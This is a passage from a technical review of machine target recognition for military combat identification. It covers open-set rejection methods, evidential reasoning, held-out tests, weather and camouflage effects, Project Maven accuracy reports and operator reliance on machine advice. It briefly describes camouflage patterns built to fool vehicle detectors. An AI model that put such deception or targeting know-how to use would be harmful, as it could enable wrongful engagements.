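They usually scale the distance by how much each class varies, so that a varied class such as "truck" tolerates more difference than a uniform one. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of whom are from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, measure distance from zero instead in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. During training, they show the network some vehicles it should reject ("confusers") and penalise it for giving confusers features far from zero or target vehicles features less than 50 from zero. In use, the system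 rejects any vehicle whose features are closer to zero than a set threshold, in the hope that a vehicle it has never seen will also have features near zero.

OpenMax, a widely used method for neural networks, turns distance into a probability. Oveis, Giusti and colleagues adapted it to radar in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*. Engineers average the correctly classified training or validation examples in each class, then fit a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. The curve gives the probability that a new object lies too far from the average to belong to the class. The method moves that share of the class's raw score to a new label, "unknown", before applying softmax.

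Suppose the curve gives a 90 per cent probability that the harvester is too far out to be a tank. In a simplified version that corrects only the top score, 3.6 of the tank score's 4 points move to "unknown" and 0.4 stay with "tank". Softmax on 3.6, 0.4, 1 and 0 then gives "unknown" 88 per cent and "tank" 4 per cent. If the harvester's features had landed in the middle of the tank cluster, the method would have moved almost none of the score to "unknown".

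*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) lists two further families of methods. One trains a network to compress and rebuild images of known objects, and rejects an input if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. The other generates artificial unknowns to train the classifier to reject unfamiliar objects. The second approach depends on the artificial unknowns resembling the real ones, which nobody can check in advance.

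*Ensembles* estimate how unsure a model is by training several networks from different random starting points and comparing them. If H is the entropy of a set of probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, then

disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of each network's H

If one network assigns 94 per cent probability to "tank" and another assigns 94 per cent to "truck", their average is 50–50 and the disagreement is 0.67 bits out of a possible 1. The disagreement is zero if both assign 94 per cent to "tank", whether or not the object is a tank. Networks trained on the same data often make the same mistake, so agreement is weak evidence that an object is familiar.

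*Conformal prediction* is the only one of these methods with a guarantee. Engineers set aside some labelled examples and compute a strangeness score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave the true label. With 99 examples and a tolerated error rate of 10 per cent, they take the 90th smallest score, q. For a new object, the system lists every label whose score is at most q. The list contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time on average, if the new objects come from the same source as the 99 examples. The system abstains if the list is empty or has more than one label.

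The guarantee doesn't cover the harvester, because its true label isn't one the system can list. If q is 0.3, the list is just "tank", and the system doesn't abstain. Engineers can use the same procedure to test for unfamiliarity instead, by rejecting anything stranger than the 95th of the 99 examples. On average, the system will then wrongly reject no more than 5 per cent of familiar objects, but there is no guarantee of how many unfamiliar objects it will catch.

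### Belief left unassigned

All the methods described so far produce ordinary probabilities or a yes-or-no rejection. *Evidential* methods, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, can also assign belief to a set of labels without dividing it among them. If a radar reading rules out an enemy but doesn't distinguish a friend from a neutral, the method would assign the belief from that reading to the set {friend, neutral}.

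Each label then has two numbers. Its *belief* is the weight that supports it alone, and its *plausibility* is the total weight on every set that includes it, which is all the evidence that doesn't contradict it. The label's probability lies between the two.

*Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (Sudano, 2015) works through a combat identification example in which a contact may be friend, neutral, hostile or unknown, with "unknown" treated as a fourth possible identity. Evidence from sensors and from the contact's origin and flight path puts a weight of 0.16 on friend alone, 0.14 on neutral alone and 0.20 on the pair {friend, neutral}. The belief in "hostile" is 0.02, the weight on hostile alone. The plausibility of "hostile" is 0.26, which also includes the weight on every larger set containing it: 0.07 on pairs, 0.09 on sets of three, and 0.08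 on the set of all four labels, which is evidence that doesn't distinguish between them.

A crew needs a single number to act on. The usual method divides each shared weight equally among the labels that share it. For "hostile" this gives 0.02 + 0.07/2 + 0.09/3 + 0.08/4 = 0.105. Sudano proposes alternatives, including one that divides each shared weight in proportion to the final probabilities, so that labels with strong support get a larger share.

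| Label | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, equal division | Probability, proportional division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.398 | 0.542 |
| Neutral | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.343 | 0.387 |
| Unknown | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.153 | 0.032 |
| Hostile | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.105 | 0.039 |

Sudano's hypothetical system displays only labels with a probability above 0.0455. The operator sees all four labels under equal division, but only "friend" and "neutral" under proportional division. Sudano presents the shorter list as an improvement because it simplifies the decision. But the evidence is the same in both cases, so the choice of formula alone determines whether the operator sees that the contact might be hostile.

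The choice could also determine whether a crew fires. A crew that considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a wrongful engagement has a threshold of 0.1, so it would fire at 0.105 and hold fire at 0.039. Sudano accepts that when evidence is mixed, conflicting or deceptive, nobody can calculate the right way to divide it. Showing the crew the range from 0.02 to 0.26 would at least make clear how little the sensor data had established.

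Evidential methods also need a rule for combining sources that conflict. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to friend and 0.01 to neutral, while another assigns 0.99 to hostile and 0.01 to neutral. Dempster's rule keeps only the combinations that agree and rescales them to sum to one. The sensors agree only on neutral, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01, so rescaling makes neutral certain even though each sensor gave it only 0.01. Yager's rule moves the conflicting weight to the set of all labels, leaving 0.9999 of the belief unassigned. This result reflects the conflict more accurately, but it doesn't give the crew an identification they can act on.

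*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system that sorts aircraft into eight types by how they move and how strongly they reflect radar. Bombers and airliners look alike on both measures, so designers list such pairs in advance. When the classifier can't separate the two types in a pair, the system assigns its belief to the pair rather than to either type.

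For example, suppose a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time gives probabilities of 0.5 for bomber, 0.4 for airliner and 0.1 for fighter. An ordinary classifier would report "bomber". This system first assigns 0.1, the classifier's error rate, to "any of the eight", which leaves 0.45 for bomber, 0.36 for airliner and 0.09 for fighter. Because the bomber and airliner figures are close, it then moves most of their weight to "bomber or airliner". The result is 0.72 for the pair, 0.05 for bomber alone and 0.04 for airliner alone.

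This deals with confusion between types the designers know about, but it does little for unknown types. The 0.1 assigned to "any of the eight" is the classifier's average error rate, so it is the same whether an aircraft is familiar or completely new, and the set contains only known types. The system correctly identified 88 per cent of aircraft types on data that Bhutia and colleagues generated themselves, but that figure comes from sorting contacts into the eight predefined types.

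### Tests with held-out targets

To test a rejection rule, researchers leave some types of object out of training and then test the system on them. Judging the result requires both the share of unfamiliar objects the system catches and the share of familiar ones it wrongly rejects. Many papers instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar object as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

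*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) used simulated radar profiles of 12 aircraft types, distorted by noise and several kinds of jamming. The network trained on nine types, with three held out, and applied OpenMax. It accepted 99.75 per cent of known aircraft as known, and its AUROC was 0.905.

Despite these figures, the system may miss most unknown aircraft. If the unfamiliarity scores of known and unknown aircraft follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.905 and a false-rejection rate of 0.25 per cent imply that the system catches only about 17 per cent of unknown aircraft. Lowering the threshold to reject 5 per cent of known aircraft would raise this to about 58 per cent. These are rough estimates because the true curves may have other shapes, but a very low false-rejection rate usually means letting many unknowns through.

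Flynn and colleagues tested their method on radar images of ground vehicles. Ten types were targets, three were confusers that the network was trained to reject, and the rest were confusers that were not in its training data. A single network trained on simulated images and 250 real ones had an AUROC of 0.912. Averaging 25 such networks raised the AUROC to 0.952. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that would mean rejecting about 76 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles along with 5 per cent of familiar ones.

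The ensemble correctly identified 92.2 per cent of target vehicles in tests without confusers. With confusers included and rejection enabled, overall accuracy fell to 74.0 per cent, largely because the system misidentified many confusers as one of two particular target types. An unfamiliar vehicle may therefore be much more likely to receive one wrong label than another, and it matters a great deal whether that label belongs to an enemy vehicle.

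The test used the threshold that best separated targets from confusers, which can only be found with labelled confusers. A force can use vehicles it has already imaged for this, but not those it has yet to encounter. The ensemble also needed real training images to outperform a single network. With only simulated training images, the AUROC fell from 0.823 for one network to 0.797 for 25, although the paper's text claims an improvement for every amount of real data.

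Yang and Zhao (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition*, report that their method rejected 80.3 per cent of unknown targets in tests on two radar image collections, OpenSAR and FUSAR. It therefore misclassified about one in five unknown targets as known ones. The rejection rate alone does not show how good a detector is.

Average results can also hide the most dangerous cases. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied objects that lie outside the known classes but close to one of them. Their test images included photographs of aircraft, whose variants can look very similar. They found that methods that compare a single score with a threshold, including recent ones, widely accept such objects as known with high confidence. A stronger encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, could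 make the problem worse. One possible reason is that an encoder that is good at ignoring differences within a class also ignores the small difference that marks a new one.

Chen and colleagues propose setting a separate evidence threshold for each class instead of one for all classes. They report that this substantially reduces false acceptances without rejecting more known objects. Unknown objects that closely resemble a known class are likely to be common in combat identification because some share its design, such as a civilian version of a military truck or a transport built on an airliner's airframe.

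### A thousand contacts, fifty of them unfamiliar

Suppose a force examines 1,000 contacts, and 50 are of types that were not in the training data. Its detector flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar contacts, about the rate that Yang and Zhao report, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 unfamiliar contacts and about 48 of the 950 familiar ones. Fewer than half of these 88 flags are correct, and the other ten unfamiliar contacts are misidentified as familiar types.

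If the detector's scores follow bell curves, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.96, slightly better than the best result from Flynn and colleagues. A stricter setting of the same detector could catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar contacts, but it would wrongly flag 20 per cent of familiar ones.

| Case | Unfamiliar caught | Unfamiliar missed | Familiar wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
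| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 unfamiliar, usual setting | 40 | 10 | 48 | 46% |
| 50 unfamiliar, stricter setting | 47.5 | 2.5 | 190 | 20% |
| 5 unfamiliar, usual setting | 4 | 1 | 50 | 7% |

In a well-mapped theatre where unfamiliar objects are rare, as in the last row, 13 out of 14 flags are false alarms, so operators have good reason to start ignoring the flags.

Whether the detector reduces identification errors depends on what the force does with the 88 flagged contacts. Under the US Navy's wartime rule for its carriers, flagging could cause more wrongful engagements, because some of the 48 familiar contacts are airliners that the old system would have identified correctly. Under the more patient rule for defending a wide area, the same flags lead to more missed threats. A force can expect fewer errors of both kinds only if it responds to a flag by gathering more evidence.

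### Resemblance and allegiance

Press claims that learning systems can identify a vehicle that is in no database are partly true. A network trained on many vehicles places similar ones near each other in its feature space, and it can also place a vehicle it has never seen near those it resembles. *SAR Target Recognition with Limited Training Samples in Open Set Conditions* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for radar images that estimates how similar an unseen category is to the known ones, to explain what it might be. The label "unknown, most like a tracked armoured vehicle" is more useful to an operator than "unknown" and much safer than "tank".

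But this only describes what the vehicle resembles, and a new vehicle that resembles the enemy's tanks may not be driven by the enemy. Even an exact match may not show who is driving, as in the Gulf War, when both sides had Soviet tanks.

Sudano's example has the same difficulty. The aircraft type that best fits his evidence is an F-16, which he notes is consistent with the rest because a neutral country in the area has 24 of them. Other countries also fly F-16s, so an operator would still need the aircraft's origin, route or radio reply to know whose it was.

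Resemblance can do harm if a later stage of the system treats it as evidence of hostility. The software that Bhutia and colleagues describe passes its estimate of an aircraft's type to a second module, which combines it with the aircraft's position and heading to predict intent. A fighter starts with a higher threat level than an airliner. If a civilian jet of an unfamiliar design moved like a fighter, the software could classify it as one and give it the higher starting threat level. An operator who saw only "hostile" would not know that the label was based partly on the jet's resemblance to a fighter.

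### Limits on detecting the unfamiliar

Better methods will catch more unfamiliar objects, but no method can catch them all. One reason is overlap. If a new vehicle produces exactly the same radar return as a known one, no calculation on that return can separate them. Partial overlap sets a ceiling:

share of unfamiliar caught − share of familiar wrongly rejected ≤ 1 − overlap

Overlap here means the fraction of probability that familiar and unfamiliar objects share across all possible sensor readings. If it is 40 per cent and the force tolerates 5 per cent false rejections, no detector using the same sensor can catch more than 65 per cent of the unfamiliar objects. To do better, the force needs another sensor or a second look from a different angle.

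A second limit applies whatever the new objects are. Any useful detector has to accept some range of readings as familiar, or it would reject every known friend and enemy. It will therefore always accept an unfamiliar object whose readings all fall within that range. Engineers can use examples of familiar objects to measure how often the detector rejects them, but they can't measure how often it catches unfamiliar objects in general, because that depends on which ones turn up. An enemy can exploit this limit by making a new weapon look like something harmless.

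Tests with held-out types help less than the number of images suggests. Suppose a detector catches every image of three held-out types, and those three are a random sample of the types it will meet in the field. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it could still fail on up to 63 per cent of new types, and thousands more images of the same three types would not lower that figure. To bring it below 5 per cent, testers would need 59 held-out types without a failure. In practice, the held-out types come from the same collection as the training types, often with the same sensor and background, so they are probably easier to catch than the types a force will meet.

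These limits apply to guarantees about detecting all unfamiliar objects, but a force can still deal well with particular gaps that it knows about. Shaya suggests a rule that doesn't require a better network. The system already has the angle from which it took an image, so it can find the nearest angle in its library for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large. A similar check could cover season, terrain or sensor model. Each check reveals some gaps that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only for types that the library already lists.

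### "Unknown" with seconds left

When a classifier has a reject option, the hardest contacts go to a person, who often has little time to decide. Sudano observes that forces normally have a preprogrammed response to "friend", "neutral" and "hostile", but that the response to "unknown" carries a high risk. The operator needs information the classifier lacked, and the sensor data may not contain it.

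*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-military test of such a handover. A vision model decided whether pictures contained a camouflaged object. It examined several altered copies of each picture, and if its answers varied too much, the system passed the picture to a person. Eight participants viewed one picture a second while electrodes recorded their brain responses, so they didn't have to press a button. The combined system's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pictures with and without an object, averaged 4.56 per cent higher than that of existing methods.

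People can therefore add useful information in about a second when the question is whether an object is present. The participants sat in a quiet room, had no reason to fear the objects, and didn't have to identify them or say whose side they were on. An air defence crew trying to work out whether a silent aircraft is a friend with a broken transponder needs a radio call, another sensor or a few minutes of watching its course, because a second look at the same image won't settle the question.

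The number of handovers also affects whether operators can keep up. If each of the 88 flags in the thousand-contact example takes 30 seconds to resolve, one operator needs 44 minutes to resolve them all. That is manageable if the contacts are spread evenly over an hour, but not if most of them arrive during a ten-minute raid. The stricter setting, with about 238 flags, would take about two hours. Operators who can't keep up will probably fall back on their standing orders for unidentified contacts.

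Displaying the reason for an "unknown" would help the crew decide how to respond. If the image is blurred, they can wait for a clearer one. If the evidence fits both a bomber and an airliner, they can check the flight plan or call the aircraft on the civilian distress frequency. If the object resembles nothing in the library, they should give no weight to the classifier's other outputs about it, including any threat rating. A single confidence figure can't distinguish these cases. The evidential methods distinguish the first two fairly well, but they need an additional test for novelty to recognise the third.

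## Accuracy of target recognition outside test conditions

Classifiers also make mistakes about objects that were in their training data. A tank under a net, in snow or seen from directly above may look little like the tank images the classifier was trained on.

### Distribution shift and incidental cues

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In a semantic shift, the new images show classes of object that were not in the training data, such as the combine harvester in the earlier example. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a network trained on images from sunny days is used in rain.

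Covariate shift causes errors partly because a classifier can learn to rely on any feature that separates the labels in its training data, even one that isn't part of the object. The best-known example is a classifier that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built in 2016 to tell wolves from huskies. They chose training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to label pictures with snow as "wolf". They created this fault deliberately to test whether people would spot it, so the example shows that a classifier can work this way, but not how often classifiers built for real use do.

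A similar cue could produce both kinds of identification error. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of tanks and trucks, and 90 per cent of the tanks stand on sand, compared with 10 per cent of the trucks. A network that learns this pattern will multiply the odds of "tank" by nine when the picture shows sand and divide them by nine when it doesn't. If a tank's shape alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for "tank", the network's final odds are 27 to 1 on sand but 1 to 3 in a forest, where it classifies the tank as a truck. It also classifies a truck on sand as a tank if the truck's shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for "truck". More test pictures from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because sand usually does indicate a tank in that collection.

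### Weather and viewing angle

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how obstructed views affect recognition. The researchers used versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures to descriptions and can therefore name vehicles without special training. The test covered 18 types of military vehicle, with roughly 30 pictures of each. The researchers hid a growing share of every picture behind small grey dots to simulate snow, thin streaks to simulate rain, or broad bars to simulate a view through vegetation.

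Scattered obstructions reduced accuracy far more than large ones. One model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when bars hid about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60 points when rain hid about as much. This may be because rain makes models rely more on the background. Maps of the pixels that influenced another model show that some of the influence had shifted from the vehicle to the background when rain covered 20 per cent of the picture, and most of it had shifted at 70 per cent.

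The team also measured robustness, which is a model's average accuracy across all levels of obstruction divided by its accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying robustness by accuracy on clear pictures gives the model's average accuracy in simulated snow.

| Model | Accuracy on clear pictures | Average accuracy over all snow levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, no extra training | 55.6% | 30% |
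| Smaller model, final layer trained on military vehicles | 88.0% | 32% |
| Larger model, no extra training | 88.5% | 63% |

Extra training raised the smaller model's accuracy on clear pictures by 32 points but barely improved it in simulated snow. A buyer who compared only clear-picture scores would consider the last two models equally good, although one is about twice as accurate as the other in simulated snow. The size of that gap is uncertain because van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once and used grey dots, a crude imitation of real snow.

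A change of viewpoint can be just as harmful. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of experimental target recognition software, which the news site Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but gave its answers 90 per cent confidence. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. Radar has similar problems, as Shaya's experiment with viewing angles showed, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target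 Recognition* (2025) lists unseen imaging conditions, changes of pose and jamming among the difficulties a radar system should be able to handle.

The misplaced confidence matters more than the low accuracy. A crew with a decision threshold of 0.9 would have accepted labels that were wrong three times in four. Confidence sometimes falls with accuracy. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of object detection in aerial images, simulated bad weather lowered the confidence of every model. A low score can prompt the operator to look again. But if the software displays only objects that score above some minimum, the operator won't see the doubtful ones, which may prevent a wrongful engagement but cause the operator to miss a threat.

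### How accurate Maven has been

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using computer vision to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. It began in 2017, and its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines them with data from many other sources.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures appeared in Military Times in March 2026. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they were about two years old when it was published. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that most of Maven's training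 data came from deserts.

Neither account gives the date of the tests, the number of images or the kinds of object. Neither establishes that the analysts and the software examined the same images, or gives a human score for bad weather, in which people also do worse. The figures are reasonable evidence that Maven was less accurate than trained analysts in good conditions at some point before 2024, but they can't show how much of the drop in bad weather is specific to the software.

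"Accuracy" can also mean different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a claim that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. Both claims could be true of the same software. If the software finds 80 of 100 real objects, it has found 80 per cent of them. If it also marks 90 rocks and shadows as objects, 90 of its 170 detections, or 53 per cent, are wrong. The first percentage measures missed threats, and the second is closer to the risk of a wrongful engagement. The same ambiguity affects the 60 per cent figure.

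Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms became less accurate on new terrain. They had become good enough in the desert, but dropped to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, they couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so they couldn't help assess damage, and a crew relying on them might have fired again at a wreck. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

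The scores then began to recover. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and that the companies supplying the algorithms retrained them, sometimes overnight. Retraining therefore works, but it requires images of the enemy in the new conditions, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. Since 2023, the Pentagon has collected pictures of Chinese ships to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. The software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that accuracy remains disappointing and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

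These accounts come from Manson's interviews with people who worked on or with the project, and they don't include test reports. She also says the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. Poor labelling added to the difficulty, since wrong labels can spoil a test as well as the training. The first people to label the training images were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent.

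More recent official numbers measure speed and volume rather than accuracy. Defense One (2025) quotes the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, as saying that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the software's help. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited one of Maven's models. The software has probably improved a good deal since the tests behind the 60 per cent figure, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure.

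### Camouflage and decoys

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from another TNO team, gives the clearest recent measurement of how camouflage affects recognition. The team trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 pictures of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the test pictures were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the main difficulty was naming its type. The detector's score, which measures how well it labels and locates vehicles in the picture, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100.

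The team then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. For comparison, they trained another detector on pictures partly hidden by plain black bars.

| Test pictures | Original training | With black bars | With artificial camouflage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
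| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Training with artificial camouflage raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss without making the detector worse on uncovered vehicles. It didn't help against multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing software imitated badly. When the researchers tuned that software on 14 pairs of pictures and used more of its output in training, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles was only 64.9. Preparing for one kind of camouflage can therefore reduce performance somewhat against the others. The test set was small and the team used only one detector, so these trade-offs may differ with other data or detectors.

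Testimony from Ukraine fits this result. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, which makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, without test data, but he sells such drones and so has little reason to understate their performance. The estimate covers missed targets and doesn't include how often the software picks the wrong object. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the newspaper leave the final decision to strike to a human operator.

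Ordinary camouflage and decoys deceive people as well as software, but some patterns mislead a detector even though a person can see the vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes such patterns, which still worked when the researchers moved the vehicles into pictures of other places of the same kind, including scenes with rain, fog and winter weather.

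Decoys cause the opposite error by making a fake target look real. In late 2020, soldiers and marines at an American base used satellite images and an algorithm to find a target in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the target was an inflatable tank in the open. Identifying it counted as a success in the exercise, but in a war the same identification could waste a missile and endanger anyone nearby.

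Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an enemy who finds a deception that works on one copy can expect it to work on the rest. A hundred human observers will rarely all fall for the same decoy. The defender can correct the copies only after someone discovers the deception, and camouflage is harder to discover than a decoy because a missed vehicle leaves no wrong label for anyone to investigate.

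### Where machines do better

Human analysts may be more accurate per image, but they can't look at most of the images. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the recordings.

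Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles are spread evenly over a large set of images, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images. At 84 per cent accuracy, they find 84 vehicles. Software that examines every image finds 600 at 60 per cent accuracy, and still finds 300 if bad weather halves its accuracy. It therefore misses far fewer threats than the analysts, even though they are more accurate. But if half of its detections are wrong, as in the early use in Somalia, the 600 correct detections come with 600 false ones. Analysts could prevent wrongful engagements by checking all 1,200 carefully. If they don't have time, the force misses fewer threats but engages more targets wrongly.

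Software also doesn't tire. Bateman and Manson discuss a case from before Maven in which five people watched drone video on one screen all day and missed a lot. Kraus recounts a raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. People and software that overlook different things can find more together than either alone. If their misses were independent, analysts who miss 16 per cent of objects and software that misses 40 per cent would together miss only about 6 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, because snow and camouflage make objects harder for both to detect.

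One supporter on the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The published scores don't support such a general claim. Another supporter argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which did not use Maven, would have lived if the project had put its software on drone cameras sooner. The software might have helped if it had detected people the crew had overlooked, but a label of "car" or "person" would not have shown whether the driver was an attacker.

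### Vehicle type, allegiance and civilian status

The tests by van Woerden and by Stein score a model on whether it names the right type of vehicle, which can make the model look either worse or better at combat identification than it is. If a NATO crew's software mistakes a German Leopard 2 for an American M1A2, the test counts an error, although both tanks are friendly and the crew would hold fire either way. Mistaking the Leopard 2 for a Russian T-90 counts as the same error, although it could get a friendly crew killed. A useful test would report the two kinds of error separately.

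Even if a classifier named every vehicle type correctly, the type wouldn't always show which side a vehicle was on. One of the 18 types in the test by van Woerden and colleagues is the T-72, which both Russia and Ukraine use. If 600 of the 1,000 T-72s in an area are Russian and the rest Ukrainian, a Ukrainian force with a perfect classifier knows only that any given T-72 has a 60 per cent chance of being hostile. If it fired at all of them, it would attack 400 friendly tanks without making a recognition error. The force has to establish allegiance from IFF, reported positions or markings, as in the Gulf War, when allies and enemies drove the same tanks.

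Civilian status is even harder to recognise, because it often isn't visible. Arthur Holland Michel gives several examples in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*. Infrared images don't record colour, which might be what distinguishes a civilian object from a military one. A classifier trained on few images of children with sticks may label a stick a gun. Even correctly identifying a gun doesn't show that the person carrying it is a fighter, since farmers carry guns to protect their livestock. Men digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb, or they may be a road crew avoiding the daytime heat. Higher-resolution images would help distinguish a stick from a gun, but they wouldn't show why a farmer is armed or why men are digging. A building's use can also change while it looks much the same from above, as had apparently happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that an American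 missile hit in 2026.

Commanders can sometimes supply the missing information by restricting where they use a classifier. Manson told Bateman about one argument for accepting less accurate recognition in a war at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave a section of ocean, almost everything that remains is hostile, and software that can detect a ship without naming its type may be good enough. Missile crews rely on the same reasoning when they treat anything in a closed strip of sky as an enemy. The high base rate of enemies makes the identification reliable, so its accuracy depends on whether the area is actually clear. If a fishing boat with a broken radio missed the warning, the software could correctly detect a vessel and the force would still sink a civilian boat.

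## Experiments on people who identify targets with machine advice

Most of the software described so far passes its label to a person, who decides what to do about the contact. That person may reject a wrong label or ignore a correct one, so the person and the software together can make fewer errors than either would alone, or more. Testing the software by itself can't show which.

### Relying too much and too little

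*Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of *commission*, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. In an error of *omission*, the user fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking an enemy vehicle that the software left unmarked. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even though the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion.

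How much an operator should rely on a machine depends on which of them is more accurate. Suppose that friends and enemies are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the operator and the machine err independently. When they disagree, the operator should follow whichever of them is right more often. If the operator is right 77 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, they will disagree in about 28 per cent of cases, and the machine will be right in 73 per cent of those. If the machine is right only half the time, the operator will be right in 77 per cent of the disagreements and should never switch. Operators can apply this rule only if they know roughly how accurate the machine is.

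### The "unknown" signal on a rifle

Infantry can use a friend-or-foe device much like the one on aircraft. A laser on the rifle sends a challenge, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A target that doesn't reply is "unknown".

The meaning of that signal depends on who is in the area. If a patrol meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, and one friendly transponder in ten fails, 110 targets will give no reply and 91 per cent of them will be enemies. If the patrol also meets 200 civilians, who carry no transponders, 310 targets will give no reply and only 32 per cent will be enemies. A soldier who learned in the first setting to treat silence as hostile would still shoot fewer friends in the second, but would endanger many civilians.

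Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments on such a device by a team from the University of Toronto and Canada's defence research agency. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published some of the results in the journal *Human Factors*. Earlier studies had not clearly defined reliance, so the team built a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of target from how ready they are to shoot. The standard formulas are

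sensitivity = z(share of enemies shot) − z(share of friends shot)

bias = −½ × [z(share of enemies shot) + z(share of friends shot)]

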